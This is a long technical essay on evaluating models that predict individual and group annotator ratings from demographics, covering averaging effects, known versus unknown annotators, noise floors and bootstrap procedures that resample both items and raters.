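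Correlation also rises when the target averages ratings from more people. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look to people, estimated the highest correlation any model could achieve with its human ratings. The ceiling was 0.37 for single ratings, 0.78 for averages of ten and 0.87 for averages of twenty. This is one reason the prompted text-only models have a correlation of 0.269 at the group level and 0.434 at the population level, although their predictions are the same at both levels.

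A larger percentage improvement is not necessarily easier to detect, because most of the residual cancels out in a paired comparison of two models. In the example above, about 780 independent ratings give a paired test of squared error an 80% chance of finding the improvement at the 5% level. Averaging them in groups of 25 leaves 31 data points and the same 80% chance. Averaging helps a little with MAE, where the test needs about 1,200 ratings individually and about 900 in groups of 25. The three test sets had between 1,308 and 10,849 ratings. These are not fully independent, but if the models had predicted numbers instead of yes or no, a correction of this size would probably have been detectable in individual predictions, at least in the largest set.

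### Why the gain kept growing

The formula for squared error also implies that the gain in points is the same at every level, which the results contradict. The residual term $\sigma^2/n$ is the same for both models, so subtracting one model's error from the other's leaves $b^2$, which is 0.04 in every row of the table above. Shrinking residuals can increase only the percentage gain.

In the study, the gain in points grew from 0.028 at the group level to 0.063 at the population level for prompted models with profile and reasoning, and from 0.017 to 0.045 for trained models.

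Better knowledge of demographic shifts is an unlikely explanation. The baseline is the average over a broad pool, so the shifts around it cancel out. If women rate an item 0.2 above the baseline and equally many men rate it 0.2 below, a model that ignores gender and predicts the baseline is off by 0.2 for each group but still matches the population average. Information about shifts should therefore help most at the group level and hardly at all at the population level.

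A likelier explanation is the yes-or-no format. The text-only version receives the same input for everyone who rates an item, so it presumably predicts the same answer for all of them, and its average for that item is 0 or 1. The versions with a profile can predict different answers for different annotators, so their averages can fall in between, where most of the true averages are.

If 40% of annotators call an item offensive, a text-only model that predicts no for everyone is wrong for 40% of them, and its squared error at the population level is 0.16. A second model that predicts yes for a randomly chosen 40% of annotators is wrong for 48% of them, but its population error is zero. The second model predicts the average perfectly without any information about who holds which view, even though it is worse at predicting individuals.

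The study's appendix has a good test of this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained several versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018 that outputs a probability. When they averaged its yes-or-no predictions, adding demographic descriptions reduced the population-level squared error from 0.120 to 0.088. When they instead estimated each item's average rating from the probabilities, which can represent a fraction directly, the descriptions no longer helped. The error was 0.029 without them and 0.030 with them.

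The LLMs also estimated directly what share of a broad pool would find the text offensive. Their text-only estimates had a squared error of 0.065 when prompted and 0.045 when trained, much lower than the error of the averaged yes-or-no predictions from any version. Adding the profile and reasoning reduced the errors to 0.050 and 0.037. But those figures come from averaging a model's estimates over all the profiles for an item, and averaging many slightly different estimates tends to reduce error by itself. Without that averaging, adding the profile and reasoning reduced the error from 0.067 to 0.059 for prompted models and from 0.050 to 0.047 for trained models, and neither difference was significant.

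Some of the remaining gain may be real. The text-only models predicted near-unanimity too often. For 37% of the items, they estimated that fewer than 10% of people would object, when this was true of only 17%. Adding a profile and having the models reason about it reduced the 37% to 26%. Indicating in the prompt that raters differ seems to improve a model's estimates for raters as a whole, which is useful but isn't the same as predicting how particular groups differ.

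The evidence for that knowledge is weaker. With reasoning, the models' predicted shifts followed the groups' overall tendencies better than the text-only predictions did. On items where a group departed from its usual tendency, the prompted models' accuracy in predicting the direction was less than four percentage points above chance. The researchers also replaced the predicted shifts in two models with shifts predicted for other, randomly chosen items. In three of four tests on POPQUORN, this raised the individual F1 score rather than lowering it.

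### A 22% gain for individuals

The 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues seems to contradict all this. Demographics and survey answers together reduced their model's individual MAE from 0.88 to 0.69. This 22% reduction is about ten times the reduction in the example with a systematic error of 0.2.

More than half of the gain depended on information that isn't demographic. Demographics alone reduced the MAE by 10%, to 0.79, and the survey answers alone did equally well. The survey asked, among other things, whether people considered toxic comments a problem and whether they had been targets of them. Someone's opinion of toxic comments in general is much more closely related to their rating of a particular comment than their age or gender is. In the decomposition, the survey answers describe part of the residual.

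Even the 10% from demographics is more than the shares of variance in the newer study would suggest. If the shape of the error distribution stayed the same, a 10% lower MAE would mean about 19% less squared error, three times the largest share of variance that any one axis explained. However, the profiles combined many attributes, including religion, politics, parenthood and sexual orientation. The model also predicted a number on a five-point scale, so its prediction could reflect a small shift. A yes-or-no prediction changes only if the shift moves the probability across the threshold. If a group's probability of calling a text offensive is 36% instead of 30%, the best prediction for each member is still no.

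The profiles may also have partly identified individual annotators, since fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one person. As in the jury learning study, the test comments were new but most of their annotators were not, so the model could have learned the habits of the one person with a given profile. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because a model that received only race, the opinion on toxic comments and the types of social media used also reached 0.79. On average, 31 people shared each of these combinations, which makes individuals hard to recognise. The 10% gain therefore probably doesn't come from recognising individuals, but the rest of the 22% could. Testing on annotators who are absent from the training data would show whether it does.

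Averaging had the opposite effect in the earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues, which also compared the average prediction for each comment with the average of its five ratings. In this comparison, demographics and survey answers reduced the MAE from 0.49 to 0.41, a 16% reduction, compared with 22% for individual ratings. If the extra information had mainly corrected a prediction error common to all five raters, the percentage would have grown with averaging. Because it shrank, much of what the model learned must have concerned differences among the five raters, which cancel out in their average.

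The figures have no intervals, and the single-attribute results are a reason for caution. Most models trained with a single attribute had a higher MAE than the text-only model's 0.88, and the one trained with gender had an MAE of 1.0. An uninformative attribute should leave the error roughly unchanged, so a rise of 0.12 suggests that training runs vary or that the set-ups differed in some other way. The 0.09 reduction in error from demographics is smaller than this rise.

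### Asking the same people twice

The residual part of the error, which Wang and colleagues call irreducible, is irreducible only for a model that has no information about the annotator beyond demographics. It comes partly from stable personal views, which a model could learn from a person's other ratings, and partly from momentary noise, which no model can predict. Researchers can estimate the noise floor, the error that this noise alone would leave, by asking people to rate the same items again.

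Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 people label 50 texts as offensive or not, twice, two weeks apart. They had chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed. People gave the same label both times in 74.4% of cases, while two different people agreed in 68.3%.

The noise floor, meaning the error rate of a perfect model, can be lower than the 25.6% rate of self-contradiction because both labels contain noise. Suppose each person has a usual answer to an item and gives the other answer with probability $q$, independently each time. A perfect model would predict the usual answer and be wrong with probability $q$, while the two labels would differ with probability $2q(1-q)$. If $q$ is the same for every person and item, then $2q(1-q) = 0.256$ and $q = 0.15$. At the other extreme, some labels never change and the rest are coin flips, which makes the floor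 25.6%. All other mixtures fall between these values, so even a perfect model would get about 15% to 26% of these labels wrong.

The two agreement rates also show how much there is to learn about individuals. Annotators contradicted themselves in 25.6% of cases and each other in 31.7%. For yes-or-no labels, the ratio of these figures is the share of the variation within an item that is noise, about 81% here. Stable differences between people account for only the remaining fifth. This estimate is rough because there were only 16 annotators, and it may not apply to ordinary comments because the texts were deliberately contentious.

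Survey answers are more stable. Ahn and colleagues analysed a dataset in which 2,058 people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Noise made up 38.8% of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer, and the other 61.2% was stable. Nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions. A general tendency to answer high or low accounted for only 6.4 percentage points.

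The same data can be used to estimate the noise floor, the lowest average error that any model could achieve. On a 100-point scale, people's second answers differed from their first by 18.4 points on average. If the noise is normal, the difference between two equally noisy answers is √2 times as large as the noise in one, so the floor is about 18.4/√2 = 13 points. This is approximate because some questions had only two possible answers. Predicting the average answer of the other participants gave an error of 24.4 points, and the LLM's error was 27.4. The best possible model could therefore improve on the average answer by about 11 points, though using 18.4 as the floor would make this look like only 6.

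Demographics would provide little of that improvement. In a related dataset from the same pool of participants, LLM predictions based on demographics explained 2.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer. A full record of their earlier survey answers raised this only to the 4.4% mentioned above. But people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific part. Small gains from demographics therefore don't mean the model has reached the noise floor.

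### Averages answer a different question

Scoring averages makes sense when someone needs the average. A moderator may want to know what share of women would find a comment toxic, without caring which women. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats a group's mean judgment as the quantity to estimate. For women's toxicity judgments, a single LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. That result is useful even if the LLM couldn't predict how individual women's ratings differ.

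Their analysis also qualifies the claim that averaging removes residual error. If errors have a correlation of $\gamma$ with one another, the variance of an average of $n$ is

$$\sigma^2\left(\gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{n}\right)$$

and it never falls below $\gamma\sigma^2$. Annotators' residuals could be correlated if, for example, they all read the same ambiguous instructions. With a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of a 25-person average would be 0.088 instead of 0.040. Correcting a systematic error of 0.2 would then reduce the squared error by 31% instead of 50%.

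A personalised content filter has to predict individuals, and accurate averages don't show that a model can do this. If we shuffle the predictions for an item among the people who rated it, the population-level scores stay the same, and so do the group-level scores if we shuffle only within groups, so neither score measures whether the predictions went to the right people.

Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained on participants' earlier answers. Training widened the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the spread in the human answers, so the simulated group looked more realistic. But the share of question-specific variance that the predictions explained fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

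A model can estimate a group's average judgment accurately without capturing how that group differs from others, because most of the average may come from the baseline that all groups share. In the study by Amin and colleagues, LLMs estimated the judgments of men, women and non-binary people more accurately than individual human annotators did. But human annotators did better than most of the LLMs when the researchers scored the estimated difference between men and non-binary people on each comment. Subtracting one group's average from another's removes the shared baseline and leaves the demographic shift, so scoring the difference tests demographic knowledge more directly than scoring either average alone.

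## Known and unknown annotators in the Beyond Demographics study

Part of the 22% gain that Fleisig and colleagues reported may have come from a model identifying people whose ratings were in its training data. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect directly. The study trained one language model on five rating tasks and tested it on both known annotators, who had ratings in the training data, and unknown annotators, who had none. Demographic attributes improved predictions for the known annotators but made almost no difference for the unknown ones.

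### Five tasks and two splits

The study combines five existing datasets, which together contain 147,648 ratings from 2,614 people in the United States. The preprint by Orlikowski and colleagues gives 147,297, because it counts about 350 fewer ratings for the safety task. Each dataset records the annotators' gender, age, race and education. Four tasks use a five-point scale, and the safety task has three answers (yes, unsure and no).

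| Task | Texts | Annotators | Training ratings per known annotator | Unknown annotators in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 1,993 tweets | 261 | 34 | 53 |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 | 35 | 53 |
| Politeness | 3,718 emails | 506 | 35 | 102 |
| Safety | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 | 244 | 25 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 tweets | 1,481 | 29 | 297 |

The total of 2,614 annotators includes 104 safety annotators, all of whom passed a quality filter. The training and test sets list 123 safety annotators, so the experiments apparently included 19 who did not pass. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* points out that the sentiment data come only from people over 50. Age can therefore make less difference in those data.

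Beyond Demographics divided each dataset in two ways. In the instance split, about 70% of the texts went into the training set and 20% into the test set, and the rest were used to choose training settings. The test texts were new, but the training data included other ratings by the same people. The annotator split divided the people in the same proportions, so nobody in the test set had any ratings in the training data, but the texts were not new. For offensiveness, all 1,500 comments appeared in training, each with about six ratings from other annotators.

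The researchers added an output layer for ratings to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model, and trained four versions. One received only the text, one received the text and the four attributes, one received the text and an arbitrary number identifying the annotator (the ID), and one received the text, the attributes and the ID.

### F1 instead of mean absolute error

Orlikowski and colleagues treated each point on the scale as a separate category and scored the models with macro-averaged F1, so their results can't be converted into points on the scale. F1 and MAE can rank models in opposite order. If four ratings are 1, 1, 5 and 5, a model that predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4 has an MAE of 1 but an F1 of zero, because it never predicts the exact rating. A model that predicts 1, 5, 5 and 1 has a worse MAE, 2, but a better F1, 0.5.

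Most offensiveness ratings fall in one category, and the model trained on text alone learned to predict mostly that category. As in the earlier toxicity example, this can hurt macro F1 much more than MAE. The model's F1 was slightly lower than that of an untrained model that followed a prompt. Information about the annotator can raise F1 by leading the model to predict rare ratings more often, but this might improve MAE less, or not at all.

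### Known annotators

For known annotators, adding attributes raised F1 on all five tasks, and adding IDs raised it much more. The jury learning experiment left open whether group information helps once a model has the annotator's ID. In this study it added little, since a model with both did about as well as a model with only the ID. A smaller experiment with Mistral 7B showed the same pattern on the two tasks it covered.

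With unknown annotators, all the added information brought only negligible gains. IDs could not have helped, because an ID that never occurred in training gives the model no information about the person. The ID version is therefore a useful control, since any change in its score must have another cause, such as the different training settings the researchers chose for each version. Attributes, however, can apply to new people. If the model had learned how older women tend to rate emails, for example, it should have predicted the ratings of unknown older women better.

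### Attributes that work as a name

Orlikowski and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that many combinations of attributes are rare. Only one person in the offensiveness data is a Black man aged 30 to 34 who did not finish high school. In training, that description appears only with his roughly 35 ratings, so the model can use it to identify him and learn his rating habits. By contrast, 17 annotators are White women in their fifties with a college degree. They share one description across about 590 ratings, so the model can learn from it only the rating habits they have in common.

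To test this explanation, Beyond Demographics compared annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set with annotators who had the most frequent combinations. The frequent group covered the top five combinations for intimacy (53 people), offensiveness (48) and politeness (97), the top three for safety (17) and the top one for sentiment (86). These totals come from adding up the published counts. The unique groups were of similar size, except for sentiment, where the group was smaller. Attributes improved F1 most for annotators with unique combinations and brought no consistent or substantial gain for the others.

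This is good evidence that attributes partly worked as IDs, but it doesn't account for the whole gain. About 60% of the annotators in the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data are in neither group because they share their combination with a few other people. If the explanation is right, the gain should shrink steadily as more people share a combination, but the published analysis covers only unique combinations and the most widely shared ones. In the sentiment data, fewer than 6% of the annotators have a unique combination, which is probably too few to explain much of the overall gain.

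The appendix mentions another possible explanation, that people with rare combinations have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. Orlikowski and colleagues consider this less likely because real IDs help so much. An experiment could test this by swapping the descriptions among people with unique combinations and keeping each wrong description in place throughout training and testing. If a description only identifies the person, the wrong one should help just as much.

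### What 30 training runs measure

Each published score is the average of 30 training runs, and its 95% interval comes from a bootstrap of the 30 scores. The runs use the same test annotators and texts but differ in their seed, a number that controls the random elements of training, such as the order of the examples. The interval therefore shows how much the average might change if someone trained the model another 30 times, but not how it might change with other annotators or texts.

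The difference can be very large. The invented numbers in the table below show how much adding attributes reduces MAE for four unknown annotators in three training runs. A negative number means that attributes made the predictions worse.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Annotator D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| Run 2 | 0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
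| Run 3 | 0.29 | −0.21 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.02 |

A bootstrap that resamples runs uses only the last column, so its 95% interval is 0.02 to 0.03 and the gain looks certain. A bootstrap that resamples annotators, using each annotator's average over the runs, gives an interval of −0.15 to 0.20. Attributes clearly helped A and C and hurt B and D, but four people are far too few to tell whether attributes help in general.

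The same contrast appears with realistic numbers. Suppose the average gain is 0.01 points, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs and 0.15 between individual annotators. With 30 runs, the 95% margin of error from retraining is 1.96 × 0.01/√30, or about ±0.004. With the 53 unknown annotators in the offensiveness data, the margin from drawing other annotators is 1.96 × 0.15/√53, or about ±0.04. The gain is therefore significant when the margin reflects only retraining, but indistinguishable from zero when it reflects the choice of annotators. Increasing the number of runs to 300 would shrink the retraining margin to about ±0.001 and leave the annotator margin unchanged.

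This matters less for the main result on known annotators. The gain from IDs was large and appeared in all five datasets, so it is unlikely to depend on which people took part. It matters much more for the small differences between the versions when the annotators are unknown.

### A failure to find a gain

Orlikowski and colleagues conclude from the negligible gains that the models learned little about how demographics relate to ratings. But their scores would look much the same if the models had learned most of what there was to learn. The paper cites earlier work in which annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in ratings. Removing 10% of the variance reduces a typical error by about 5%, which is 0.04 points if the MAE is 0.8. If individual gains vary as much as in the example above, the margin of error is about ±0.06 for the 25 unknown annotators in the safety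 data, ±0.04 for 53, ±0.03 for 102 and ±0.02 for 297. The gain from even a perfect demographic model could therefore go undetected in some of these test sets. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may reflect small demographic effects more than language models being unable to learn them.

Evidence that attributes bring no useful gain would require a further calculation. Researchers would choose in advance the smallest gain that matters, then compute an interval for the measured gain by resampling the unknown annotators with all their ratings. If the whole interval lies between minus and plus that threshold, the versions with and without attributes are equivalent for practical purposes. F1 would have to be recomputed on every resample because it is not an average of the annotators' own scores. No new training is necessary if the predictions still exist, and combining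 the five tasks would bring the number of unknown annotators to 530.

### Separating new people from new texts

The two splits in *Beyond Demographics* differ in their texts as well as their annotators. Unknown annotators rated texts that other people had already rated in training, whereas known annotators rated new texts. A text-only model therefore has an advantage on unknown annotators, because it can learn roughly how people rate each text, much like using the item's mean rating. This leaves less room for annotator attributes to improve its predictions.

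*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) separates the two changes. Its evaluation framework distinguishes annotators, who provide the training ratings, from users, the people a finished system will serve, and tests only on users. In the standard setting, the texts they rated are also new to the model. A variant adds other people's ratings of those texts to the training data. The table shows F1 scores for RoBERTa, a small language model, with and without the users' traits, which are mostly demographic.

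| Dataset | New texts: text only | New texts: with traits | Known texts: text only | Known texts: with traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.575 |
| Abusive language | 0.567 | 0.558 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Hate speech | 0.688 | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| AI safety | 0.340 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.453 |

Traits made little difference on the first three datasets. On the fourth, the source of the safety task in *Beyond Demographics*, traits added only 0.013 when the conversations were known, as in the annotator split, but 0.060 when they were new. Familiar texts may therefore partly explain the negligible gain in the annotator split. Access to other people's ratings of the same conversations raised the text-only score by 0.100, more than traits did. The table has no intervals, and the abusive language data have only six annotators, so small differences in the table mean little.

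Each rating from an unknown user also provides more information about them. In another test, Lo and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B with five of the user's earlier ratings. This raised F1 from 0.593 to 0.626 on hate speech and from 0.290 to 0.355 on AI safety, while prompting with traits alone gave 0.515 and 0.298. On abusive language, however, the earlier ratings lowered F1 from 0.502 to 0.330.

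### Later results on unknown annotators

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, tested how much the benefit of demographic information depends on which annotators and comments are in the test set. They split a large hate speech dataset at random 1,400 times, each time keeping both the test annotators and the test comments out of training, and trained each model with five seeds. They scored models by the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks hateful examples above non-hateful ones, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking. In one split, adding demographics changed the AUC by −0.01 points. In another, it raised the AUC of the same kind of model from 64.73 to 66.01. Shuffling the demographics between annotators gave 64.54, which is evidence that the improvement came from the demographics themselves. However, Cai and Zafarani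 chose that split to illustrate favourable conditions, so its gain isn't typical. In their main comparison on this dataset, adding demographics to five trained models changed the AUC by between −0.11 and +0.60 points.

The gain tended to be slightly larger when more of the attribute combinations in the test set also occurred in training. No person was in both sets, so the models could not have used these combinations to recognize annotators from training. This suggests that they learned a real but weak demographic pattern. The correlation between overlap and gain was 0.16 with three labels and 0.08 with two, so overlap accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in gains between splits.

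*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* adds a harder test: models trained on one dataset predicted ratings in two others. All the annotators were unknown, and demographics did not help with individual predictions. F1 was 0.362 with text alone, 0.340 with profiles and 0.345 with profiles and reasoning. In the same study, one model trained without five demographic groups predicted individuals from those groups about as well as those from other groups. The model may generalise across groups, but a model that ignores the profile would produce the same result.

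Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) report a more favourable result in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. On a hate speech dataset, their best model with detailed attributes reached an F1 of 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a text-only model. But they split the data by text, and 2,315 of the 2,316 annotators had ratings in the training data, so the model could again have used detailed profiles to identify individual annotators. The comparison is also flawed because the text-only model learned from majority votes instead of individual ratings. In addition, the text-only model was unusually weak with the text encoder used in the main results. With BERT as the encoder, F1 was 0.698 for text alone and 0.708 with attributes.

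### Reporting the two scores separately

These studies test four different situations:

| | New texts | Texts that others rated in training |
|---|---|---|
| Known annotators | Instance split of Orlikowski and colleagues; Zhang and Çöltekin | Lowmanstone and colleagues |
| Unknown annotators | Standard setting of Lo and colleagues; Cai and Zafarani | Annotator split of Orlikowski and colleagues; variant setting of Lo and colleagues |

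A result from one cell doesn't apply to another. For example, Lowmanstone and colleagues found no reliable increase in error for people who had rated fewer items, but everyone in their data had at least one rating in training, so the finding doesn't cover people with none.

Researchers should report results for known and unknown annotators separately, because the score on a mixed test set depends on the proportion of each. If an annotator ID reduces the MAE by 0.10 for known annotators and by nothing for unknown ones, the same model shows a gain of 0.09 when 90% of the test ratings come from known annotators and 0.05 when half do. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), for example, splits its data by text and allows some annotators to appear in both training and test sets.

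The model's use determines which of the two scores matters more. The jury learning system draws its jurors from people who have already rated comments, so the relevant score is accuracy on known annotators. A content filter for new customers has to work for people it has no data on, and a high score on known annotators is little evidence that it will. Reports of either score should also give the number of annotators it is based on, the number of ratings the model had from each of them, and whether the training data included other people's ratings of the test texts.

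## Resampling both items and raters

The offensiveness test of unknown annotators in *Beyond Demographics* used about 2,600 ratings from only 53 people. An interval that treats these ratings as independent is too narrow, because one person's ratings resemble each other, and so do different people's ratings of the same text. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters when comparing two models. Their p-values were higher when the bootstrap accounted for who had rated what, and on one dataset, detecting the same difference took twice as many ratings.

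### Ratings that share a person or an item

The clearest case is DICES-350, the source of the safety task in *Beyond Demographics*. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Everyone judged every conversation, which produced 43,050 ratings. Statisticians call this a fully crossed design.

A model that misjudges how cautious one person is will tend to be wrong about that person in conversation after conversation. A confusing conversation will tend to cause errors for many of the 123 people. To separate the two effects, write the model's absolute error for annotator $a$ on item $i$ as

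$$e_{ai} = \mu + u_a + v_i + w_{ai}$$

where $\mu$ is the MAE over all the annotators and items that the researchers might have sampled, $u_a$ is how much harder this annotator is to predict than the average one, $v_i$ is how much harder this item is, and $w_{ai}$ is whatever remains. The three varying parts are independent and have variances $\sigma_A^2$, $\sigma_I^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$.

Now average the errors over $N$ items and $K$ annotators. The average covers $NK$ ratings, but these contain only $K$ different values of $u$ and $N$ different values of $v$. The variance of an average of independent values is their variance divided by how many there are, so

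$$\text{Var}(\text{MAE}) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{NK}$$

Anyone who treats the ratings as independent divides all three variances by $NK$, which is right only for the last one.

Suppose that people had rated the DICES conversations on a five-point scale, and that the variances were 0.04 for items, 0.04 for annotators and 0.40 for the remainder. These values are illustrative. They add up to 0.48, a standard deviation of 0.69, which is close to the 0.7 assumed earlier for the jury learning errors. The variance of the MAE is then

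$$\frac{0.04}{350} + \frac{0.04}{123} + \frac{0.40}{43{,}050} \approx 0.00045$$

and its square root, the standard error, is 0.021. The naive calculation gives $\sqrt{0.48/43{,}050} = 0.003$. The 95% margin is therefore about ±0.042 points, while the naive one is ±0.007.

In this example, items and annotators account for only a sixth of the variance in single errors but 98% of the variance in the MAE. If one person gave hundreds of ratings, even a weak correlation among them is enough to make an interval several times too narrow.

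The same formula applies to the paired difference between two models' errors. Pairing cancels much of the item variance, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also points out for benchmark questions. Some annotator variance remains, because a change to a model can reduce the error for some annotators and increase it for others, as in the earlier example with four annotators.

### Three ways to draw a resample

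Pandita and colleagues used three bootstrap procedures, which they call S1, S2 and S3. Each builds a new dataset with a chosen number of items and ratings per item, and either number can be larger or smaller than in the original.

S1 draws items and raters separately:

1. Draw items at random with replacement.
2. Draw raters from the whole pool at random with replacement.
3. Keep the ratings that the drawn raters gave the drawn items.

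S2 draws raters afresh within each item:

1. Draw items at random with replacement.
2. For each drawn item, draw raters with replacement from the people who rated it.
3. Combine these ratings, without keeping track of the people who appear under several items.

S3 draws batches of items that have their own raters:

1. Draw enough batches to supply the required number of items.
2. Within each drawn batch, draw items with replacement.
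3. For each drawn batch, draw raters with replacement from the people who rated it, and use the same drawn raters for all its items.

The right procedure depends on how the researchers assigned items to people.

| Dataset | Who rated what | Procedures used |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 people each rated all 350 conversations | S1, and S2 for comparison |
| Stanford toxicity data | Five people rated each batch of 20 comments | S3, and S2 for comparison |
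| D3CODE | 4,309 people each rated some of 4,554 texts | S2 |

S1 suits DICES because any drawn person has a rating for any drawn conversation. In Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, two people drawn at random have usually rated no comments in common, so S1 would produce an almost empty table. S3 keeps the five raters of a batch together, but many people rated more than one batch, and S3 treats them as a different person in each.

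S2 is strictly correct only if nobody rates more than one item, and none of the three datasets meets that condition. D3CODE has about 33 ratings per text, and its participants rated about 35 texts each on average. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that sparse or overlapping designs may need a different procedure. The larger sister dataset of DICES-350 also has such a design, in which 173 people in India and the United States each rated part of a set of 990 conversations.

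The illustrative variances from above show what each choice does to the standard error in a table the size of DICES:

| What the bootstrap draws | Standard error it gives |
|---|---|
| Single ratings | 0.003 |
| Items, each with all its ratings | 0.011 |
| Items, then raters within each item (S2) | 0.012 |
| Annotators, each with all their ratings | 0.018 |
| Items and annotators separately (S1) | 0.022 |
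| *Correct value from the formula* | *0.021* |

S2 does little better than drawing items alone, although it also resamples raters. If one person is unusually hard to predict, S1 includes or omits all of that person's ratings together, and the MAE of the resample changes noticeably. S2 includes the person for some conversations and omits them for others, so the effect averages out over 350 conversations.

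### What the simulation found

Pandita and colleagues simulated two models, A and B, rather than evaluating real ones. In each run, the reference ratings are a resample drawn by S1, S2 or S3. Model A's answers come from a second draw of raters for the same items, so A differs from the reference only in which raters answered. Model B's answers come from a similar draw, but the simulation then changes a fraction of them at random. B is therefore worse than A by construction, and a sound test with enough data should detect this.

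For comparison, the researchers simulated equally good models by mixing A's and B's answers at random. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of cases in which A's lead over B was larger in the simulation with mixed answers than in the one where B is worse.

They tried nine budgets between 100 and 50,000 ratings, with between 1 and 100 ratings per item. The table shows the smallest budget at which MAE gave a p-value below 0.05 when 30% of B's answers were perturbed, and the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

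| Dataset and procedure | Total ratings | Ratings per item | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, S1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 |
| DICES, S2 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.020 |
| D3CODE, S2 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.034 |
| Toxicity, S2 | 500 | 9 | 0.011 |
| Toxicity, S3 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.034 |

On DICES, the p-value for 1,000 ratings was 0.020 under S2 and 0.032 under S1. This comparison is weak partly because the researchers picked the best split for each procedure, which was 25 conversations with 40 ratings each for S2 and 10 conversations with 100 ratings each for S1. With 1,000 repetitions, each p-value also has a standard error of roughly 0.005, so the gap of 0.012 could partly be simulation noise.

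The other results strengthen this conclusion. Pandita and colleagues scored the models with eight measures. On DICES, at the same budget, seven reached significance under both procedures, each with a higher p-value under S1. The eighth, precision, reached significance only under S2. When they perturbed 20% of B's answers instead of 30%, MAE needed 2,500 ratings under S1 and 1,000 under S2, while the F1 score needed 50,000 under S1 and 5,000 under S2.

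On the toxicity data, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 under S2 to 1,000 under S3 for MAE, and from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy. The numbers tested were widely spaced, so the true requirement for MAE lies somewhere between 250 and 500 under S2 and between 500 and 1,000 under S3. The increase for MAE could therefore be anything from slight to almost fourfold.

The DICES result may slightly overstate the effect of raters, because Pandita and colleagues apparently kept the 19 raters who failed the quality filter. Some of them finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. A rater who always gives the same label adds to the differences between raters, which S1 counts in full and S2 mostly averages out.

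The column for ratings per item needs even more caution. Only five people rated each toxicity comment, so a resample with 20 ratings per item repeats the same five people's answers several times. At that setting, S3 needs only 50 comments, which come from three batches and were therefore rated by at most 15 people. The researchers call this oversampling a poor substitute for collecting more ratings. They also cut DICES down to five raters and found that its p-values then behaved like those of the toxicity data. The low requirement of 500 toxicity ratings under S2 may therefore result from the small number of raters per comment rather than from the comments themselves.

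### A different mean absolute error

In this simulation, Pandita and colleagues calculate MAE from the distribution of labels for each item, not from each annotator's error. They average the absolute differences between the share of raters who chose each label and the share of the model's answers that gave it. If 60% of the raters and 50% of the model's answers call a conversation unsafe, the difference for that label is 0.10, regardless of which raters gave which answers.

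This measure depends heavily on the number of ratings per item. Suppose that exactly half of all people would call an item unsafe, and that a perfect model calls it unsafe with probability 0.5. With one rating and one model answer, the two disagree half the time, so the average error is 0.50. With five of each it is 0.25, and with 100 of each it is 0.06, although the model is perfect in all three cases. More ratings per item remove noise from the measure, which helps to explain why the simulation favoured 40 or 100 ratings per item.

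Per-annotator MAE has no such noise to remove, because each rating has its own prediction, and a single rating of an item gives one valid observation of the model's error. The lesson about dependence still applies, since the variance formula holds for any average over a table of people and items, but the p-values, budgets and numbers of ratings per item do not apply to per-annotator MAE.

### How earlier studies treated raters

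The 2026 study tests an assumption that its authors and their colleagues had made for several years. In *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*, Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,393 image-label pairs, each checked by five people. They described annotation as selecting an item and then selecting people to rate it, and they designed their bootstrap to match. In a footnote they admitted that real annotators are not chosen anew for every item, but they expected this to matter little as long as each person saw few items.

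Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, built the first version of the simulator. It generates ratings from a known distribution, so researchers can compute the true p-value and check how close a bootstrap on a single test set comes to it. They tried six ways of resampling 1,000 items with five responses each, and recommended drawing items and keeping all the responses to each one. When the two systems differed slightly, this method's estimate was off from the true p-value by 0.002 at best, compared with 0.063 when only the first response to each item was used.

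That is good evidence for keeping individual responses, but it can't show that drawing items alone is sufficient. The simulator generated the responses to each item independently of those to other items, so no simulated rater was consistently strict or lenient, and ignoring raters did no harm.

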